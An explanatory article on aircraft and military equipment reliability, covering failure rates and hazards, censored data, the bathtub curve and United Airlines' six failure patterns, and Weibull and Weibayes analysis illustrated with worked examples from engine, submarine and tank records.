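# Why early failure rates mislead: infant mortality, wear-out and changing reliability in aircraft service

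## How failure rates are measured, and what early service means

Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails, at what age and for what reasons. Its most familiar measure is the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Airlines use failure rates to plan maintenance and stock spare engines. But a rate measured soon after an engine or component enters service is often a poor guide to its rate some years later. The rate changes as parts age, weak units fail and are removed, designers correct faults, mechanics sometimes introduce new ones, and aircraft pass to airlines that fly them differently. Software and AI models pose a related problem because their makers keep replacing them.

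Much of the vocabulary needed to tell these effects apart is older than aviation. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, traces the theory to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to price policies on ships and lives.

### Failures, exposure and rates

NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a United Airlines study for the US Department of Defense, defines a failure as any unsatisfactory condition. It separates functional failures, which flight crews usually report, from potential failures, which mechanics usually find before the item stops working.

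The failure rate depends on which engine removals are counted as failures. Between May and July 1974, United removed 42 Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 turbine engines from its Boeing 737s and classed 30 of those removals as failures. The engines flew about 58,400 hours in that period, so the failure rate was 0.51 per 1,000 hours. If United had counted every removal, the rate would have been 0.72.

Engine records often include a narrower event, the in-flight shutdown, in which an engine stops, or the crew stops it, during flight. The US legal definition, reproduced in PilotsCafe's *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)*, covers all causes, including icing and objects sucked into the engine, but excludes an engine that immediately relights automatically. It applies only to ETOPS, the rules under which twin-engine airliners may fly far from a diversion airport. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*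 (2007), the final rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a part on shutdown rates.

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in hours, flights, cycles or uses. For most aircraft equipment it means flying hours from takeoff to landing, added up over all the units, so 50 engines that fly 100 hours each have a total exposure of 5,000 hours. Hours are a convenient but imperfect measure of wear, because takeoff and climb strain an engine far more than cruising does. If two engines have equal hours, the one with more takeoffs will have deteriorated further.

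With *r* failures over a total exposure *T*, the arithmetic is short:

- Failure rate = *r* / *T*. Six failures in 9,000 hours make 0.667 per 1,000 hours.
- Mean time between failures = *T* / *r*. The same six failures make 1,500 hours.

The two numbers are reciprocals, and neither gives any information about the ages at which the units failed. Each is calculated for a stated period and population.

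### Survival, hazard and the units that have not failed

To account for age, engineers use the survival function, *S*(*t*), the probability that a part lasts beyond age *t*. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of failure by that age, then *S*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*). In United's 1974 data, *S* was 0.692 at 1,000 hours since the engine's last shop visit and 0.639 at 1,200 hours. Roughly 69 engines in 100 would therefore reach 1,000 hours, and 64 would reach 1,200.

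The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a part will fail once it has survived to a given age. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the formula as *h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / [1 − *F*(*t*)], where *f*(*t*) is the failure density, the share of the original group failing per unit of time at age *t*, and 1 − *F*(*t*) is the share still surviving at that age. In United's data, 5.3 percent of all engines would fail between 1,000 and 1,200 hours (0.692 − 0.639 = 0.053), but only 69.2 percent were still running at 1,000 hours, so an engine that reached that age had a 7.7 percent chance (0.053 / 0.692) of failing in the interval. NIST compares the hazard to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may show a different speed at the next.

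Many engineers use "failure rate" and "hazard" interchangeably, as NIST notes, and this causes confusion. The hazard applies to a particular age, whereas the failure rate combines all the ages at which the fleet flew. The two agree only when the hazard is constant. With a constant hazard *h*, the fraction of units surviving to age *t* is *S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*), the mean time between failures is 1/*h*, and about 37 percent of units survive to an age equal to that mean. A mean time between failures of 1,500 hours is therefore a poor measure of a unit's "life", because nearly two thirds of the units fail before 1,500 hours.

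Most service records also include units that have not failed yet. A unit still running at age *c* gives a censored observation, meaning that its life is known only to be longer than *c*. When a study stops at an age fixed in advance, the number of failures is left to chance. The precision of an estimated failure rate improves with roughly the square root of that number, however many units were observed, so the rate is harder to estimate precisely for good equipment, which fails less often. According to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

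A failure process is stationary when its probabilities do not change over the period considered. If *N*(*t*) is the number of failures up to time *t*, stationarity implies that the expected number in any interval of length *s*, written E[*N*(*t* + *s*) − *N*(*t*)], is the same wherever the interval begins. People who use last year's failure rate to forecast next year's are assuming something close to this, usually without saying so. Stationarity concerns the fleet's service over time, while the hazard concerns the age of one part, so a constant failure rate across the fleet does not guarantee a constant hazard for the part, or the reverse.

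### Fifty engines, two averages

In an example from Nowlan and Heap, the mean time between failures is more than four times the average age at failure. United followed 50 newly installed JT8D-7 engines until each had either failed or flown 2,000 hours. Twenty-one failed, the earliest after 4 hours and the latest after 1,986. The failed engines had flown a total of 18,076 hours, and the 29 that reached 2,000 hours had flown 58,000. Total exposure was therefore 76,076 hours, which gives a failure rate of 0.276 per 1,000 hours and a mean time between failures of 3,622 hours. But the average age of the failed engines was only 861 hours.

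Both figures divide by 21. The difference lies in what goes on top:

76,076 / 21 = 18,076 / 21 + 58,000 / 21

The first term on the right is the 861 hours. The second, about 2,762 hours, is the survivors' flying hours divided by the number of failures, and it accounts for the whole gap. Looking only at the failed engines leaves out 29 of the 50 engines and three quarters of the hours.

The average age at failure also depends heavily on when the study stops, since this one could not include failures at ages above 2,000 hours. Nowlan and Heap list the individual failure ages, so it is possible to work out what United would have found if it had stopped sooner.

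| Study stops at | Failures | Total hours flown | Average age at failure | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 8 | 22,711 | 214 hours | 2,839 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 14 | 42,370 | 455 hours | 3,026 hours |
| 1,500 hours | 15 | 60,006 | 500 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 21 | 76,076 | 861 hours | 3,622 hours |

The average age at failure quadruples as the study lengthens, although the engines are the same throughout. The mean time between failures also varies, but with no steady trend, and some variation is expected with so few failures. (By the square-root rule, the final rate, based on 21 failures, has a standard error of about 22 percent.) If United had run all 50 engines until they failed, there would have been no survivors' hours to add, and the two averages would have been equal.

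The 3,622-hour figure is a ratio, and it does not establish the engine's true life or show that 861 hours is a mistake. No engine in the sample flew more than 2,000 hours, so reading the ratio as an average life assumes that the hazard beyond that point resembles the hazard before it. The sample contains no evidence about the later hazard.

Nowlan and Heap are wary of forecasting from such a test. They argue that the rate of 0.276 would be an accurate prediction if the airline replaced every engine with a new one at 2,000 hours and the 50 were a random sample of the supply. But airlines repair expensive engines and reinstall them, and a repaired engine may not fail at the same rate as a new one. Manufacturers also correct the most common faults, which should lower the rate. And because operators want results quickly, they usually study the first engines to enter service, which are hardly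 a random sample of the supply.

### Young parts, young fleets and young designs

These warnings involve different kinds of youth, and the phrase "early in service" covers all of them.

A part is young when it has had little use since it was new or since its last shop visit, depending on the convention. United's 1974 study reset an engine's age to zero after any shop repair, because the repair might be extensive. Under an older policy, only a complete overhaul reset the age, and a repaired engine returned to service at the age it had when it was removed. An engine with 2,000 hours since overhaul and 100 since repair is therefore 100 hours old under the study's rule and 2,000 hours old under the older policy. A part's age determines its position on its hazard curve, such as the "bathtub" curve, which falls, levels off and then rises.

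A fleet is young when even its oldest unit has few hours. If no engine has flown 3,000 hours, the record cannot contain a failure at that age, however likely such failures may turn out to be. Airlines take delivery of aircraft slowly, and Nowlan and Heap point out that the oldest and newest units may end up five years or more apart in age. This spread is useful because a rise in hazard will appear in the few oldest units while most of the fleet is still well short of that age. Until some units are old, a good record shows only that the equipment is reliable when young.

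A design is young when its makers have corrected few of its faults. The JT8D engines of the Boeing 727 entered service in 1964 with a high hazard that rose quickly with age. Modifications reduced it within months, and by the end of 1971 United could find no relation between the engine's age and its reliability. In 1964 both the engines and their design were young. An engine built in 1971 was also young when it was delivered, but its design had already had seven years of correction.

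A single published failure rate mixes all three. Suppose an analyst sorts a fleet's flying hours by the age and design standard of the part. The overall rate is then a weighted average,

failure rate = Σ (share of exposure in each group × failure rate in that group),

where Σ means "add up over all the groups". The age of the parts decides which groups they fall into, the youth of the fleet leaves the high-age groups empty, and a correction to the design changes the rates inside the groups.

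United's 1974 figures show how much the share of hours flown at each age can change an overall failure rate. Engines with up to 1,800 hours since their last shop visit flew 46,300 hours and had 18 failures, or 0.39 per 1,000 hours. Engines past that age flew only 12,100 hours but had 12 failures, or 0.99 per 1,000. The overall rate was 0.51. A fleet of identical engines that entered service too recently for any to have passed 1,800 hours would have a published rate of about 0.39, roughly a quarter lower. Twelve failures are too few to estimate the higher rate precisely, but it is clear enough that the newer fleet's rate would make its engines look more reliable than they are.

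The same sorting partly explains why Nowlan and Heap's book gives two failure rates for the JT8D-7, 0.276 per 1,000 hours in a 50-engine study and 0.51 in a 1974 study. Only the 50-engine study stopped at 2,000 hours. Cutting the 1974 data off at the same point leaves 21 failures in 48,400 hours, or 0.43 per 1,000, which closes about a third of the gap. The rest may reflect a different mix of new and repaired engines, design changes or harder flying. Chance could also plausibly produce a difference of that size, with 21 failures in each of the two samples compared.

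## How failure risk changes with the age of a part

When United checked its own records, few types of equipment followed the bathtub curve, in which the failure rate eventually climbs as parts wear out. Engineers had long expected all aircraft equipment to follow roughly that pattern. The failure rate did climb for United's JT8D-7 engines, which in 1974 failed about two and a half times as often after 1,800 hours since their last shop visit as they did before that.

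### What happens inside the part

Nowlan and Heap describe failure in terms of the stress on a part and its resistance to that stress. The part fails when the stress exceeds its remaining resistance. An aircraft tire is a simple example because its resistance is its tread depth, and each landing wears away a roughly predictable amount. The three regions of the bathtub curve have different physical causes.

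Early failures come from parts that start with too little resistance. Materials and manufacturing vary, so nominally identical parts differ slightly in strength when new, and a part with a serious defect may break under ordinary loads. Assembly errors can also make a sound part fail early. Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair*, by the consultants Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette, gives the examples of a misaligned bearing, which carries extra load, and an unlubricated one, which may seize within minutes if it turns fast enough. As the weak units fail, the hazard among the rest falls.

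In the middle region, parts fail because of chance overloads. A jet engine's fan blades, for example, may run for thousands of hours under ordinary loads and then break when they hit a single goose. If overloads arrive at a steady rate and the part has not weakened, the hazard is constant, so an older part is no more likely to fail than a newer one. An overload that does not break the part may still permanently lower its resistance or make it deteriorate faster.

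The final rise in failure risk comes from accumulated damage. Repeated loading fatigues metal until it cracks, and its resistance to failure then drops faster. In the JT9D engines of the Boeing 747, hot exhaust gas burns the nozzle guide vanes, and hard carbon particles from the combustor erode them. Corrosion also weakens metal over time, especially at sea. Parts can still wear out at different ages. Nowlan and Heap give the example of two parts of the same type and similar initial strength that fail at 850 and 1,300 hours because they meet different stresses and react to them differently.

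### The six patterns

United was rapidly lengthening the time between overhauls when it drew its curves, and it wanted to be sure that the longer intervals were not making equipment less reliable. For each type of item, its analysts sorted failures and operating time by age since manufacture, overhaul or repair, and calculated the hazard in each age band. The curves fell into six patterns.

| Pattern | How the hazard changes with age | Share of item types | Early failure rate compared with later |
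|---|---|---|---|
| A (bathtub) | High, then steady or gently rising, then a marked wear-out zone | 4% | Higher than in middle life |
| B | Steady or gently rising, then a marked wear-out zone | 2% | Lower than in old age |
| C | Gradually rising, with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% | Lower |
| D | Low when new or just out of the shop, then a quick rise to a steady level | Part of the 89% for D, E and F | Lower |
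| E | Constant at all ages | Part of the 89% | The same |
| F | High, then constant or very slowly rising | Part of the 89% | Higher |

Piston engines typically followed pattern B, turbine engines C and electronic equipment F. Only A and B, together 6 percent of the items, had a marked wear-out zone. The 89 percent in D, E and F could not benefit from an age limit, a rule requiring mechanics to overhaul or discard every unit at a set age. Engineers often call the failures in these three groups "random", meaning that after any early period the hazard no longer depends on age, though each failure still has a cause.

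An age limit may not save money even when the hazard rises with age. According to the survival curve that United drew from its 1974 data, JT8D-7 engines with no age limit would fail about 552 times in a million hours. Overhauling every engine at 2,000 hours would prevent 136 of those failures, leaving 416. But the airline would also send 302 engines to the shop that had not failed, so total shop visits would rise from 552 to 718. Nowlan and Heap calculate that this would save money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than about 45 percent as much as repairing a failed engine, leaving aside the cost of disrupted flights.

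The percentages count types of item rather than failures, so a valve that rarely fails has the same weight as a pump that often does. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) misreads them when it gives the random share in United's study and two others as 77 to 92 percent of "total failures". Suppose an airline has 100 types of item, and the six with a wear-out zone each fail ten times as often as each of the other 94. Those six types would account for 60 of every 154 failures, or 39 percent.

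Some of the curves may also be less certain than they look. Nowlan and Heap consider 20 functional failures enough to draw a survival curve, and accept 10 if necessary. Twenty failures spread evenly over five age bands leave four in each, and a rate based on four failures has a standard error of about 50 percent. A curve drawn from so few failures would show a steep jump in the hazard, but it could easily look flat if the hazard rose by half between the first band and the last.

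### Simple parts and complex assemblies

The items with marked wear-out were mostly simple ones, such as tires, brake pads, piston-engine cylinders, compressor blades and airframe parts. A simple item has only one or a few failure modes (ways of failing), so its failures tend to cluster around one age. A complex item has many failure modes, each with its own average age at failure, and the clusters overlap.

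If the modes are independent and any one of them can stop the item, their hazards add:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₁(*t*) + *h*₂(*t*) + … + *h*ₙ(*t*)

If a part's hazard rises tenfold with age, from 0.01 to 0.10 failures per 1,000 hours, the wear-out is obvious when the part is studied alone. But if the part belongs to an assembly whose other failure modes contribute a steady 1.00 failures per 1,000 hours, the assembly's total rate rises only from 1.01 to 1.10, or 9 percent, which is too small an increase to detect in most service records.

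A complex item can still show wear-out if one failure mode dominates. The hazard of the Boeing 727's generator did not rise with age until 2,000 hours, when its bearings began to fail. A bearing failure usually destroyed the generator. Replacing the generator cost about $2,500, while a new bearing cost $50. United found it worthwhile to overhaul the generators and discard the bearings every 4,000 hours.

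However, adding hazards together does not fully explain the flat curves. If some hazards rise with age and none falls, the total must rise too. Adding them can turn a sharp wear-out zone into the gentle slope of pattern C, but it cannot produce the level line of pattern E. The line stays level only if wear-out contributes very little at the ages observed or someone removes worn parts before they fail.

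### How inspection flattened the CF6-6's failure curve

United's record for the General Electric CF6-6, the engine of the Douglas DC-10, illustrates the second explanation. Nowlan and Heap plot two curves against the engine's age since its last shop visit. The upper curve, which gives the chance that an engine will go to the shop early for corrective work, rises with age. The lower curve, which covers only the functional failures that flight crews reported, is flat. The gap between them consists of potential failures found on inspection and widens with age.

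Such inspections could be simple. To check for broken tie bolts in the JT9D's turbine, mechanics turned the fan very slowly and listened at the tailcone for the rattle of loose bolts. An engine with three or fewer broken bolts could stay in service, but if there were four or more, mechanics had to look inside with a borescope, a viewing tube, within 75 hours. The same engine's nozzle guide vanes were due for their next inspection in 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours, depending on the extent of the damage.

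The CF6-6 did deteriorate, and its rate of functional failures stayed steady partly because of the inspections. If United had inspected less often or less carefully, some of the faults that led to early removals would presumably have become failures in service. An analyst who had only the crews' reports would have concluded that the engine did not age, although the shop's records showed that it did. Nowlan and Heap still saw no case for overhauling the engines at a fixed age, because functional failures did not depend on age and the early removals were preventing them.

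### Wear-out that the records miss

The same doubt extends to all six patterns, because United inspected and repaired its equipment as it aged, and lengthened a maintenance interval only after the first units to reach the old limit proved sound. If every unit went for overhaul at 3,000 hours, a wear-out zone starting at 4,000 could not appear in the curve. Some parts never get near their wear-out zone in service. Manufacturers test turbine disks to find their average life and set a "safe-life" limit at a conservative fraction of it, and airlines discard each disk by that age.

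US Navy submarines provide a direct example of repairs hiding wear-out. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, by Tim Allen, describes three years of work at SUBMEPP, the office that plans maintenance for the submarines' non-nuclear equipment. Its analysts divided each component's failures at each age by the number of units that had been in service at that age. They could restart a component's age at zero after any repair that renewed it, or only after a scheduled renewal.

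The choice changed the result for a desurger, a device that damps pressure surges. When the analysts counted some unscheduled repairs and part replacements as renewals, the failure rate of the desurger's rubber bladder rose sharply at 133 months, and the desurger fitted pattern B. When they counted only scheduled renewals, it fitted pattern C. The second method treats a desurger as old even if its bladder was recently replaced, so its low failure rate lowers the average for old units. As Reliabilityweb notes, most of SUBMEPP's curves use this method, which blurs any sudden rise. The study therefore probably classed some components with a marked wear-out zone as merely deteriorating.

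### Ships, submarines and tanks

Of the 52 types of submarine component that SUBMEPP analyzed, 71 percent had a steady failure rate after their early years. Another 17 percent deteriorated gradually, and 12 percent had a marked wear-out zone. Reliabilityweb compares the 71 percent with 89 percent at United, 92 percent in a 1973 aircraft study by Broberg and 77 percent in a 1982 study of Navy surface ships. In all four studies, most types of equipment showed no lasting rise in failure rate with age. Both aircraft studies cover equipment from the 1970s or earlier.

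The share of items that did deteriorate ranges from 8 percent in Broberg's study to 29 percent in SUBMEPP's. SUBMEPP's figure covers 52 component types and has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between it and United's 11 percent. Corrosion may explain part of the gap. The 1982 study found marked wear-out in 20 percent of items, which the Navy's analysts attributed partly to the sea. SUBMEPP's sample was also mostly mechanical, which may have contributed.

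SUBMEPP's criteria would have lowered its figure for gradually deteriorating components. A component counted as gradually deteriorating only if the share failing each year rose by more than 0.3 percentage points per year of age and age explained at least 10 percent of the variation. Reliabilityweb defends the first threshold on the grounds that a failure rate of 10 percent a year would take 33 years to double at that slope. The threshold is less reasonable for reliable components, because one with a failure rate of 2 percent a year could more than double that rate in ten years and still count as steady.

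The studies differ even more on infant mortality. The 1982 surface-ship study found it in 32 percent of items and SUBMEPP in only 8 percent, well below the aircraft studies. The Navy tests its vessels at length before they enter service, and the reporting system SUBMEPP used starts only when a submarine joins the fleet, so most of the early failures had probably happened before reporting began.

The Navy used these curves to decide whether to keep replacing the hydraulic cylinders of the torpedo tubes on Trident-class submarines every 160 months. Most of the recorded defects in the cylinders that work the slide valves were fluid leaks, and only one was a functional failure. The failure rate of these cylinders did not rise with age, and regular pressure and timing tests caught deterioration early, much as inspection did on the CF6-6. The Navy stopped the scheduled replacements and estimated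 that this avoided $2.3 million in costs. Reliabilityweb adds that this will be a real saving only if the trend continues, because nobody can project a failure rate beyond the ages in the data.

Late maintenance can supply some of the missing data on parts at those ages. In the thesis *Methods to Reduce Backlogged Maintenance of Los Angeles Class Submarines*, Musselwhite (2021) fitted failure models to submarine components, some of which had worked past their normal limits because the Navy had deferred their maintenance. Musselwhite warns that the quality of the Navy's records may limit the method.

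Evidence from tanks seems at first to contradict United's. In *The Effects of Equipment Age on Mission-Critical Failure Rates*, Peltz, Colabella and colleagues (2004) studied 1,567 of the US Army's M1 tanks. After allowing for distance driven and location, they found that the rate of failures that put a tank out of action rose by 5 percent, plus or minus 2, for each year of the tank's age. Over 14 years, that compounds to about double the original rate, with a range of about 1.5 to 2.6 times. The M1 is a complex item, and Army mechanics had been repairing these tanks all along.

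But the two studies measure age differently. United reset an item's age to zero after a repair or overhaul, whereas a tank's age runs from its manufacture. A tank can become less reliable over the years even if its failure rate is fairly flat between repairs. Peltz and colleagues knew the ages of the tanks but not of the parts inside them. In some subsystems the effect of age faded beyond a certain point, probably because mechanics had by then replaced many of the original parts. The study also compares old and new tanks over a single period of less than two years, and the newer ones were often a different model with different electronics, so the researchers could not completely separate the effects of age and design.

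### The bathtub curve's critics

United's figures suggest that the bathtub curve is uncommon, and other critics doubt its shape. Wong and Lindstrom (1988), in *Off the bathtub onto the roller-coaster curve*, cite a 1981 finding that the hazard of electronic equipment keeps falling throughout its useful life, so the curve has no flat bottom. They also discuss the "freak" failures that engineers know from burning in semiconductors (running new devices for a time so that the weak ones fail before delivery). These failures appear as a hump in the hazard curve, which makes it look like a roller coaster.

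Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, dispute the left-hand end of the curve, arguing that the hazard of a real product is unlikely to fall from the first moment of use. It would instead rise to an early peak and then fall. This is physically plausible, because even a badly made weld usually needs some use before it breaks. Klutke and colleagues advise caution in using the curve to plan burn-in. A burn-in that ended before the peak would leave most of the weak units in the batch, and they would be delivered just as their risk was increasing.

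United's curves cannot settle this point. Its analysts used age bands 200 hours wide for the JT8D-7, so a peak at 20 hours would only make the first band look high. Patterns A and F are therefore compatible with Klutke and colleagues' argument. The early peak may hardly matter to an airline planning maintenance, but a manufacturer choosing the length of a burn-in needs to know when the peak occurs.

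The bathtub curve still has some merit. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, notes that it combines three other curves, and all three mechanisms are real. The one submarine component that followed the bathtub pattern was an electromechanical device with numerous valves. Most of its early failures were electrical and most of its later ones were in the valves, so different parts of the device produced the two ends of the curve.

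A flat or falling curve may also be part of a bathtub curve. Factory tests can remove the early failures from the record, and inspection, age limits or retirement can remove the late ones. The six patterns also have no common time scale. Moore and Plucknette suggest that infant mortality might last a day for an electronic instrument, a month for a bearing and a year for a transformer, so records for the same calendar period could cover different parts of each curve.

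But if the final rise in failure rate can always lie beyond the age of the oldest unit in service, no record can disprove the bathtub curve, and the curve does not help an airline predict when a particular engine will start to wear out. The airline has to estimate that from its own oldest units, few of which may have failed.

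## Weibull analysis with few failures and many survivors

Engine makers usually make that estimate with the Weibull distribution, a family of curves that can represent a falling, constant or rising hazard. Waloddi Weibull presented it to American engineers in 1951, with examples ranging from the strength of steel to the height of British men, and claimed only that it "may sometimes render good service". Robert Abernethy admits in *An Overview of Weibull Analysis* that he was one of many sceptics at the time. He later helped develop the method at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, and *Weibull Analysis Handbook* (Abernethy, Breneman and colleagues, 1983) sets out this work for the US Air Force.

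The distribution has two parameters, the shape β and the characteristic life η. The share of parts surviving to age *t*, and the hazard at that age, are

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/η)^β]

*h*(*t*) = (β/η)(*t*/η)^(β−1)

If β is 1, the hazard stays at 1/η. Doubling a part's age multiplies the hazard by 2^(β−1), so the hazard quadruples if β is 3 and falls by about 30 percent if β is 0.5. At age η, the exponent in the first formula is −1 for any β, so 63.2 percent of parts have failed by then.

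### Drawing a line through the failures

Taking logarithms twice turns the survival curve into a straight line:

ln[−ln *S*(*t*)] = β ln *t* − β ln η

An engineer can plot the failures on Weibull probability paper, draw a line through them and read the shape parameter β from its slope. Each point's horizontal position is the age at failure, and its vertical position is the estimated share of parts that would have failed by that age. The engineer estimates this share from the order of the failures, usually with the median rank, a value as likely to be too high as too low. For the *i*th failure among *N* parts, the median rank is roughly (*i* − 0.3)/(*N* + 0.4), so the first failure among five parts goes at about 13 percent rather than 20.

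Survivors complicate the order. Abernethy and colleagues describe a laboratory test of eight compressor rivets in which five broke and three were suspensions, because they loosened without breaking or the lug beside them broke first. The rivet that left the test at 10 minutes might otherwise have failed first, last or anywhere in between. Averaged over all those possibilities, it pushes each later failure back by a fraction of a place. After every suspension the engineer recalculates the step from one failure to the next:

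step = (*N* + 1 − previous adjusted rank) / (1 + number of parts still to come)

With *N* = 8, the step to the first failure is 9/8, or 1.125. The second suspension, at 45 minutes, lengthens the step to (9 − 1.125)/6, or about 1.31.

| Time | Result | Adjusted rank | Estimated share failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Suspension | – | – |
| 30 minutes | Failure | 1.13 | 10% |
| 45 minutes | Suspension | – | – |
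| 49 minutes | Failure | 2.44 | 25% |
| 82 minutes | Failure | 3.75 | 41% |
| 90 minutes | Failure | 5.06 | 57% |
| 96 minutes | Failure | 6.38 | 72% |
| 100 minutes | Suspension | – | – |

The line through these five points has a slope of about 2 and reaches 63.2 percent at about 100 minutes. Leaving out the three suspensions gives the same slope but cuts η to 80 minutes.

### Maximum likelihood

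The other common method, maximum likelihood, needs no plot. It picks the β and η that make the observed record most probable. Each failure at age *t* contributes the density *f*(*t*), and each survivor of age *c* contributes *S*(*c*). The likelihood is the product of all these contributions. For any given β, it is greatest when

η = (Σ*t*^β / *r*)^(1/β)

where *r* is the number of failures and the sum covers every part, failed or not. Substituting this η leaves one equation for β, which a computer solves by repeated approximation:

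Σ(*t*^β ln *t*) / Σ*t*^β − 1/β − (1/*r*) Σ ln *t* (failed parts only) = 0

The two methods can give different results for the same data. Abernethy and colleagues apply both to seven parts, five of which failed, and get a β of 1.80 from the plotted line and 2.26 from maximum likelihood. The two values of η differ by only 4 percent. But the estimated age by which 1 percent of parts fail, which matters more for safety, is about 400 cycles from the plotted line and 640 from maximum likelihood.

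### Weibayes and the hundred parts

Suppose that 100 parts have each flown about 1,000 hours and one has failed. A plot would contain a single point, and a line of any slope can pass through it. Maximum likelihood can't determine β either if all 100 parts, including the failed one, have exactly 1,000 hours, because the likelihood keeps rising as β increases.

Weibayes avoids the problem by taking β from earlier failures of the same kind, or from the physics of the failure, and using the formula above only to estimate η. Here Σ*t*^β is 100 × 1,000^β and *r* is 1, so η = 1,000 × 100^(1/β).

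| Assumed β | η | Failed by 1,000 hours | Failed by 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000,000 hours | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 100,000 hours | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 10,000 hours | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 4,642 hours | 1% | 24% |
| 5 | 2,512 hours | 1% | 91% |

Every row has the same early record of one failure in about 100,000 hours of exposure, or 0.01 per 1,000 hours. At 3,000 hours, the hazard is still 0.01 per 1,000 hours if β is 1, but it is 0.27, or 27 times as high, if β is 3. An airline that plans to fly all 100 parts to 3,000 hours should expect 3 failures if β is 1 and 24 if β is 3, and it cannot tell from its average failure rate so far which value applies.

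Weibayes can also be used when nothing has failed. Engineers conventionally set *r* to 1, as if the first failure were about to happen. The probability of seeing no failures is exp[−Σ(*t*/η)^β], which is 37 percent at the resulting η. A smaller η would make that probability lower, so engineers treat this η as a lower limit with 63 percent confidence. Setting *r* to 2.3 raises the confidence to 90 percent.

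Abernethy and colleagues use the convention to judge a redesigned compressor case. The old case had failed 15 times in service, with a β of about 5 and an η of about 2,130 hours. Three redesigned cases ran without failure for 1,600, 2,900 and about 3,000 hours, which puts their η above 3,400 hours at 63 percent confidence and above 2,900 hours at 90 percent. If the redesign had changed nothing, the chance of all three running that long without failure would have been about 1 in 30,000. These figures all assume that β is still 5.

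In 1983 Robert Abernethy and colleagues wrote that Weibayes was never preferable to a fitted Weibull and was only a remedy for weak data. In his later overview, Abernethy considers it more accurate than a fitted Weibull when failures are extremely few and β is well known from earlier experience.

### Forecasting a fleet's failures

Once engineers have β and η, they can forecast how many parts will fail in the coming year. A part that has reached age *t* and will fly another *u* hours has a chance of failing equal to

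[*F*(*t* + *u*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

Adding this up over every part in service gives the expected number of failures. The total does not include failures of replacement parts.

The 1983 handbook includes a forecast for a type of bearing in which the cage (the ring that holds the rollers apart) had fractured in 6 of 1,703 units, at ages from 230 to 1,510 hours. The fitted line had a β of 2.3 and an η of 6,487 hours. It put the age by which 10 percent of the bearings would fail at about 2,430 hours, against a design target of 8,000, so the manufacturer began a redesign at once. At 25 flying hours a month, the forecast was about 12 more failures in the next year.

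Managers also used the same curve to choose an inspection interval. It gives each bearing a 1.3 percent chance of failing by 1,000 hours, 6.5 percent by 2,000 and 28 percent by 4,000. If every inspection leaves the bearing as good as new, inspecting it every 1,000 hours lowers its risk of failing by 4,000 hours from 28 percent to about 5 percent, because it faces the 1.3 percent risk four times. If the hazard were constant, restoring the bearing to new condition would not reduce its risk of failure.

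However, the bearing forecast was probably too high. Adding up *F*(*t*) over all the bearings at their current ages should give roughly the number of failures so far. With the ages that Abernethy and colleagues list, the sum is about 12, twice the 6 that had occurred. Keeping β at 2.3 but calculating η from the Weibayes formula gives an η of about 8,900 hours and lowers the forecast for the next year from 12 failures to 6.

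| Inspection interval | Failures by 4,000 hours, η = 6,487 | Failures by 4,000 hours, η = 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 89 | 45 |
| 2,000 hours | 221 | 109 |
| None | 477 | 251 |

The number of failures roughly halves in every row, but inspecting every 1,000 hours still prevents about four fifths of them. The relative benefit of an inspection depends mostly on β, so it can be a safer basis for a decision than the forecast.

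When several parts of an engine can fail and mechanics renew them all at the same shop visit, engineers simulate the fleet. For each failure mode, the computer draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and converts it into a life of η[−ln(1 − *U*)]^(1/β). It then simulates whichever event comes first, a failure or an inspection. The forecast is the average over many repetitions.

Abernethy and colleagues simulated a fleet whose engines had four failure modes. Lengthening the inspection interval from 1,000 to 1,200 hours raised the expected failures over two years from about 25 to 33. Nearly all the increase came from the two modes with a β above 4, which were cracks in the vane and case and cracks in the combustion chamber. The expected failures from overheating and cracked oil tubes, whose hazards rose more gently, hardly changed.

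### How far three failures can mislead

When there are few failures, the fitted β tends to be too high, as in the bearing forecast. Kenneth Abernethy (1985) measured this bias in *A Monte Carlo Study of Weibull Reliability Analysis* for NASA, which wanted to use Weibull methods on the Space Shuttle main engine. Test and flight results came from fewer than 30 engines, and the sample for a major component might include fewer than five failures.

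He generated artificial records of about 50 parts each from Weibull distributions with a known β, stopped observing each part at a random time, and fitted the results by maximum likelihood. Each average below comes from 100 records.

| True β | Average estimate, 3 failures | 5 failures | 10 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.03 | 1.75 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
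| 3 | 3.78 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.07 |

With three failures, the estimate is on average 26 to 38 percent too high. An engineer cannot count on this bias as a safety margin, because about 40 of every 100 estimates were below the true value and would make a worn part look safer than it is.

Kenneth Abernethy also tested 90 percent confidence intervals, which he calculated by keeping every value that did not lower the likelihood too much. Even with three failures, the intervals contained the true value in 84 to 95 of every 100 records. He calls this reasonably accurate, though with only 100 records per case the percentages are uncertain by about 3 points. An accurate interval can still be too wide to help with planning. In an example from the 1983 handbook, 45 failures with no survivors give a β of 1.84 and a 90 percent interval from 1.52 to 2.23, and three failures leave β far less certain.

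For many of the Shuttle's failures, engineers knew only that the part had failed between two inspections. One practice was to date every such failure to the end of its interval, which Kenneth Abernethy describes as optimistic. He added an option to NASA's program to use only the interval itself, and he expected the two methods to give significantly different results for intervals as long as the Shuttle's.

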